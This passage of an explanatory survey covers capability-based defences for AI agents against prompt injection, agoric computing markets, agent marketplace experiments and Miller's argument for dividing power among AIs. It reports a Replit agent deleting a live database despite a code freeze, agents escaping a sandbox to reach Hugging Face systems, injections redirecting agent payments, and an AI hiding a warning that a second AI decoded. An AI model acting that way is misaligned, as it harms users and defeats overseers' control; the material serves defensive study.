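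With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret in any trial. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was secure in 98.5% of trials, failing twice when the user posed as someone with authority. MiniMax M2.5 was secure in 91.6%, giving in to three injections and eight of the 11 malicious requests. Both models also completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Sonnet completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without, and MiniMax 90.0% and 88.3%. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's large gap is due to the test setup, since it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

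The group wrote the attacks to test exactly the design's guarantee, so the software should score perfectly if the compiler and library have no holes. The perfect score is therefore evidence that the software works as intended, but it doesn't measure security in general. The group also ran AgentDojo, an existing set of prompt-injection tests, and TACIT blocked every injection except one.

Writing Scala did not make the agents noticeably worse at their jobs. The group compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and on repairing real software:

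| Model | Task | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Shop | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Shop | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Shop | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Software repair | 43.3% | 41.7% |

In the customer-service tests, the compiler rejected at most 8% of the programs, and the agents usually fixed them within one or two attempts.

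The researchers state several limits to the guarantee. An agent can still give wrong answers. It could also leak a secret slowly through timing, for example by working longer when a certain word appears in a document. If the agent is allowed to start outside programs, the compiler cannot check what those programs do. Users must also trust the compiler, the library and the second model, and someone has to mark the right folders as classified.

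A follow-up, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), lets a program call the model in the middle of its own code. The model writes the missing piece, and the compiler checks it against the surrounding program. The model can use only the tools and data available at that point, so a programmer limits an agent by choosing where to place the call. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece as a whole, so if the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance but has a type error later on, none of it runs and the balance stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also cite Miller's thesis for what they mean by "capability".

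### Similar designs without Miller

Several other systems for controlling agents use the word "capability" without citing Miller. Two of them deal with an attack that a list of permitted tools cannot stop, in which the agent calls the right tool with values the attacker chose.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) places a checkpoint between the agent and its MCP servers. The checkpoint issues a short-lived signed token for each approved call, and an agent can pass a token to a helper only with the same or tighter limits. It also tracks where important values came from. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill and a document supplies a different recipient, the checkpoint blocks the payment. On AgentDojo, this cut the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage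 points respectively. The paper cites Hardy and macaroons, a 2014 design for restricted web credentials.

In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and Mao present IntentCap, a system that lets only one source set each part of a permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report a problem in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the tables, but only the user may supply the repository's name, so hidden text in a PDF cannot change it. In a replay of 3,746 recorded events, IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When Zheng and colleagues removed the distinction between sources, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it. They cite Hardy, as well as Dennis and Van Horn.

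Cloudflare's model for agents, described in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, starts instead from BeyondCorp, Google's policy of not trusting a request merely because it comes from inside the company network. The paper cites neither Hardy nor Miller, and it uses "capability" to mean the set of actions that a policy allows. The model's most distinctive part is a "Trust Ratchet", which removes access as a task proceeds. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's accounts. Before the report reaches the agent's language model, the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and to the processor's support desk. If a note in the accounts then tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support request, the agent cannot send it. Cloudflare also runs Cap'n Web, which descends from Miller's CapTP, but Silverlock's paper does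 not connect it to the agent model.

These designs share Miller's aim of giving each task little authority, but a central checkpoint applies a policy to every call, whereas in Miller's model holding a reference to an object is enough to call it. Like seL4 and CHERI, these designs are not evidence of Miller's influence.

### Harm within granted access

The main objection to all these systems is that an agent can do damage with access it was right to have. Snoeck, in *Capabilities Can't See Your Agent's Objective*, bases the argument on an incident in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, after Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent's credentials allowed it to write to the database. Snoeck accepts that the permissions were too broad, but thinks that arguing about them misses the point, because a credential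 determines what an agent may do, not whether a particular action still serves the user's request.

The Replit case is a weak example of this. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and as Silverlock writes, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." With a revocable capability, Lemkin could have turned off the agent's write access during the freeze and still let it read. If the agent had been given only a copy of the database, it could not have deleted the original.

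Snoeck's argument is stronger when a task requires a dangerous power. An agent that clears out old customer records must be able to remove records. Its user can limit the damage by restricting it to one table, or by giving it a tool that archives records instead of erasing them, but the agent can still remove the wrong customers' records. Software cannot easily catch this mistake because, as AGNTCY observes, the user's goal is written in ordinary prose and a server cannot check a call against it. AgentCap requires the agent to declare an intent, but the model supplies the declaration. A person can still approve the riskiest actions, provided approval requests are rare.

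Narrow grants of access also depend on the software that enforces them. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents trying to solve a benchmark exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their sandbox. They reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for anything that would help them solve it.

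## Markets and checks among software agents

Object capabilities control what a program can reach, but they do not determine which programs get a scarce processor or block of memory. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that programs should buy and sell these resources. They called the approach "agoric", after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city.

### How the market would work

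Under the proposal, machine owners charge programs for processor time and storage. Each program passes its costs on to whoever it serves and may add a royalty for its author, so the final user pays for everything.

Suppose a second of processor time costs 1 cent, and a user asks a report program for a report with one chart.

- The report program orders the chart from a chart program. The chart program uses two seconds of processor time (2 cents), adds a 1-cent royalty and charges 3 cents.
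- The report program pays those 3 cents, uses one second of processor time itself (1 cent), adds its own 1-cent royalty and charges the user 5 cents.
- Of the 5 cents, the processor's owner gets 3 and the two authors get 1 each.

The chart program must also decide whether to keep the chart in case someone else wants it. Miller and Drexler's rule is to store a result when

cost of storage < rate of requests × cost of recomputing.

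If four users an hour want a chart that costs 2 cents to compute, recomputing it each time costs 8 cents an hour. Storing it costs 3 cents an hour, so the program keeps a copy. If other programs then bid the price of storage up to 10 cents an hour, the chart program deletes its copy and recomputes the chart on request. The storage goes to a program that will pay more for it, and no central scheduler has to compare the two uses. Miller and Drexler took this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices sum up knowledge that no central planner could gather.

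A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller 1988), describes how to sell storage and processor time. Programs rent storage from "landlords", and a program that others depend on can charge them a fee to cover its rent. Landlords evict programs that cannot pay, which also clears out unused data. This works even for a ring of objects that refer only to each other but sit on different companies' machines, which is hard for ordinary methods to remove. The ring earns nothing, so it runs out of money and is evicted, and the companies never have to show each other their data.

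For processor time they chose an auction. A waiting program is not running, so it cannot raise its own bid and might wait forever. They therefore let bids rise automatically:

current bid = starting bid + rate of increase × time waited.

The program that bids highest runs and pays the second-highest bid. A program therefore has no reason to guess what others will offer and can bid what the processor time is worth to it.

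### Why the market needs controlled access

A program can charge for its work only if customers cannot avoid paying. If the report program could read the chart program's code, it could copy the code and stop buying charts. If it could change the code, it could remove the royalty. Miller and Drexler therefore tied markets to object capabilities from the start by requiring "capability security", in which an object can get access to another only in the ways Miller's thesis later called endowment, introduction and parenthood.

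Processor time and memory also need owners. Many schedulers give each running process an equal turn, so a program can get more processor time by starting more processes. In the agoric design, the program would have to pay for each process.

Software protection cannot stop a computer's owner from copying what is stored on it. Miller and Drexler suggested keeping the valuable part of a program on a secure remote machine, or in a sealed box that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it. Much commercial software now takes the first approach, running the display on the user's device and the rest on the seller's servers.

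### When trading costs too much

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets are so efficient. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a seller, agreeing on terms and keeping accounts, and that a company avoids many of them by directing its own staff.

Miller and Drexler applied this to programs. If a negotiation used half a cent of processor time (again an invented figure), it would add 10% to the cost of a 5-cent report, but it would cost 50 times as much as a dictionary lookup worth a hundredth of a cent. They expected small objects to group into "firms" that do not trade internally, somewhat larger objects to keep accounts without negotiating, and only large objects to bargain.

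Some recent writers think AI removes this obstacle. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) expect tiny payments to become common because software will handle the hassle. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" Coase's transaction costs. This is plausible for costs that are human effort. But the limit Miller and Drexler described also included the computing used to negotiate, and two language models bargaining in prose use far more of it than a program looking up a price.

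### Artificial intelligence and the missing markets

Miller and Drexler expected their market to speed progress in artificial intelligence, though they did not think the market needed AI to work. Knowledge is spread across many people, who would have a reason to put it into programs if they earned a fee for each use. They advised selling services rather than the knowledge itself, since buyers can copy knowledge and pass it on. AI companies now charge for each use of models that stay on their own servers, but the models learned mostly from huge collections of text, not from a market of small paid services.

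The paper also argued that a market can itself be intelligent, even if it has no goals of its own. The paper measured intelligence by the range of goals a system can achieve for people, and how quickly and efficiently it can achieve them. By that measure, society as a whole is more intelligent than any person in it.

Miller and Drexler gave three reasons why nobody had yet built an agoric system. Better programming methods had let small, trusting teams manage ever larger programs, so there was no urgent need for one. In small systems, accounts and negotiation were not worth the overhead. And the large computer networks served universities and governments, where people who wrote useful software earned reputation instead of money. Miller and Drexler expected demand to grow along with the networks.

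The networks did grow and become commercial, but the markets were slow to appear. Researchers stayed interested. In 1993, Wellman cited the 1988 paper in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, and a 2006 survey, *FOSS-Based Grid Computing*, listed the rising-bid auction among market methods for sharing computers. But in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, Lai could not find "even one commercially or freely available system" after 17 years of research. Lai thought system designers still doubted that the economic approach was useful, and urged them to build and test more real systems.

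Renting processors and storage from cloud companies has since become normal, but usually at list prices, and the companies' own software decides which machine does the work. Even in systems made of many AI agents, according to *Holos* (2026), designers typically treat economic mechanisms as "peripheral add-ons". The 1988 paper's explanation was therefore incomplete, since scale alone did not create these markets. The paper's use of Coase fits the outcome better, because a cloud company is a very large firm, and directing its own machines costs less than having every program bargain.

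### Agoric's smart contracts

Miller's company Agoric took its name from the 1988 proposal. It makes software for smart contracts, which are programs that hold assets and release them according to fixed rules, usually on a blockchain. Agoric's contracts run in Hardened JavaScript. Each payment is an object, and a program can spend it only if the program has a reference to it. When two strangers trade, a framework called Zoe holds what each has put in and ensures that each gets either what they asked for or their own assets back, even if the contract has a bug.

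Agoric's contracts, which trade digital assets, put the paper's ideas about property and currency into practice. They do not test its more unusual idea of using a market to allocate memory and processor time among the parts of a program.

### Economies of AI agents

Interest in markets for software returned in 2025 with AI agents that can shop and negotiate. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to form an economy of their own, and ask how far its problems could spread to the human economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden market collapse. Among other things, they propose giving every user's agent the same budget of a special currency to bid for shared resources. They also want payment to flow back along a chain of agents, so that an agent whose work helped another earns a share. This closely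 resembles Miller and Drexler's royalties.

Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft are more concerned with who controls the market. Agents might deal freely with one another across an open web, or a few large companies might confine them to "walled gardens" like today's app stores.

Neither paper cites Miller or Drexler, and neither does the paper on Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to test such ideas. The indirect links are faint. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 1996 book *Market-based control*, and the Magentic researchers cite later work by Wellman. But economists have studied markets for much longer than computer scientists have, so the resemblance is not evidence of Miller's influence.

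### How agents behaved in a test market

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), some agents acted as customers and others as restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The agent scored well if it met all the customer's requirements at a low price.

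When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the following problems appeared:

- **Speed beat quality.** Agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times.
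- **More choice made results worse.** When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.
- **Some agents were easy to trick.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation. Prompt injections in business descriptions often redirected all of the payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

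These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The first result matters most for the agoric proposal, because prices cannot guide a market if buyers do not compare them. Miller and Drexler had cited experiments in which very simple traders reached efficient prices, but those traders took part in formal auctions, which compare offers automatically. A marketplace could do the same by holding back all offers until a deadline. For dishonest sellers, the 1988 paper suggested rating services that buy anonymously and sell their findings, which would be harder to fool than an agent reading a seller's description of itself.

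### Miller's case for dividing power

Miller's public view of AI builds on the idea that society is already a kind of superintelligence. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit where he is a senior fellow, he compared AI safety to the problem James Madison faced in designing the US Constitution. Madison could not count on officials being good, so he divided power among institutions that would restrain one another. Miller contrasts this approach with the view that a single AI will take over, and proposes object capabilities as one way to make interactions among many AIs secure.

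Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann set out the argument at length in their book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, gives two reasons against building one dominant system, even a well-meaning one. Nobody knows how to specify good values for it, since people have never agreed on them. And a country that believed a rival was about to build such a system would have a motive to attack first, even if it was mistaken.

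The book proposes adding AIs to existing society as many specialised participants, each with limited power. An AI that is a small player among many has a reason to uphold the rules, because it relies on the others to get things done. The authors accept that divided power is slow, and care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than reaching the best one.

### How far alignment writers took this up

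Duettmann (2024) posted an updated version of *Gaming the Future* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. She presented the book as background to the institute's AI grants and to "d/acc", a movement that favours speeding up defensive technologies. In its 2026 call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, the institute asks for ways for agents to monitor one another and for "checks and balances that no one party controls". Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. The call does not mention Miller, and it points to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who wrote a series of forum posts on "boundaries", for a theoretical foundation.

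Critch proposes that agents with different values can cooperate by agreeing on which boundaries to respect, such as those around a person or a community, without first merging their preferences into one set of goals. Forum discussion of boundaries has listed Miller's object-capability model as a related approach from computer security. A program in an object-capability system cannot use an object it has no reference to, whereas Critch's boundaries hold only if the agents choose to respect them or someone can enforce them.

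### Collusion and unequal power

Dividing power works only if those who hold it do not collude. The book describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI held damaging inside information about Microsoft and had orders not to reveal it. Asked for investment advice, the AI replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human observers did not understand the remark, but a second AI recognized it as a warning. AIs meant to check each other could conspire in the same way.

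The book proposes combining several imperfect safeguards: choosing agents carefully, inspecting how they work, limiting what they can do, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. It acknowledges that better tools are needed. The Foresight Institute's call also acknowledges that systems that make cooperation easier can make collusion easier, and asks researchers for solutions. Object capabilities can block all communication between two agents, but agents that must exchange messages to do their work can hide other messages inside them.

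Humans might also be too weak to benefit from the arrangement. A critic in the forum discussion of the chapter pointed out that voluntary cooperation has been good for humans but not for orangutans, which have little to offer human society. People could likewise lose out to much more intelligent AIs through trades they freely accept, because they make mistakes about what is good for them. Software that recognised those mistakes would need much of the knowledge of human values that the book hopes to do without. Tomašev and colleagues report early evidence of a milder form of the problem, in which more able AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users.
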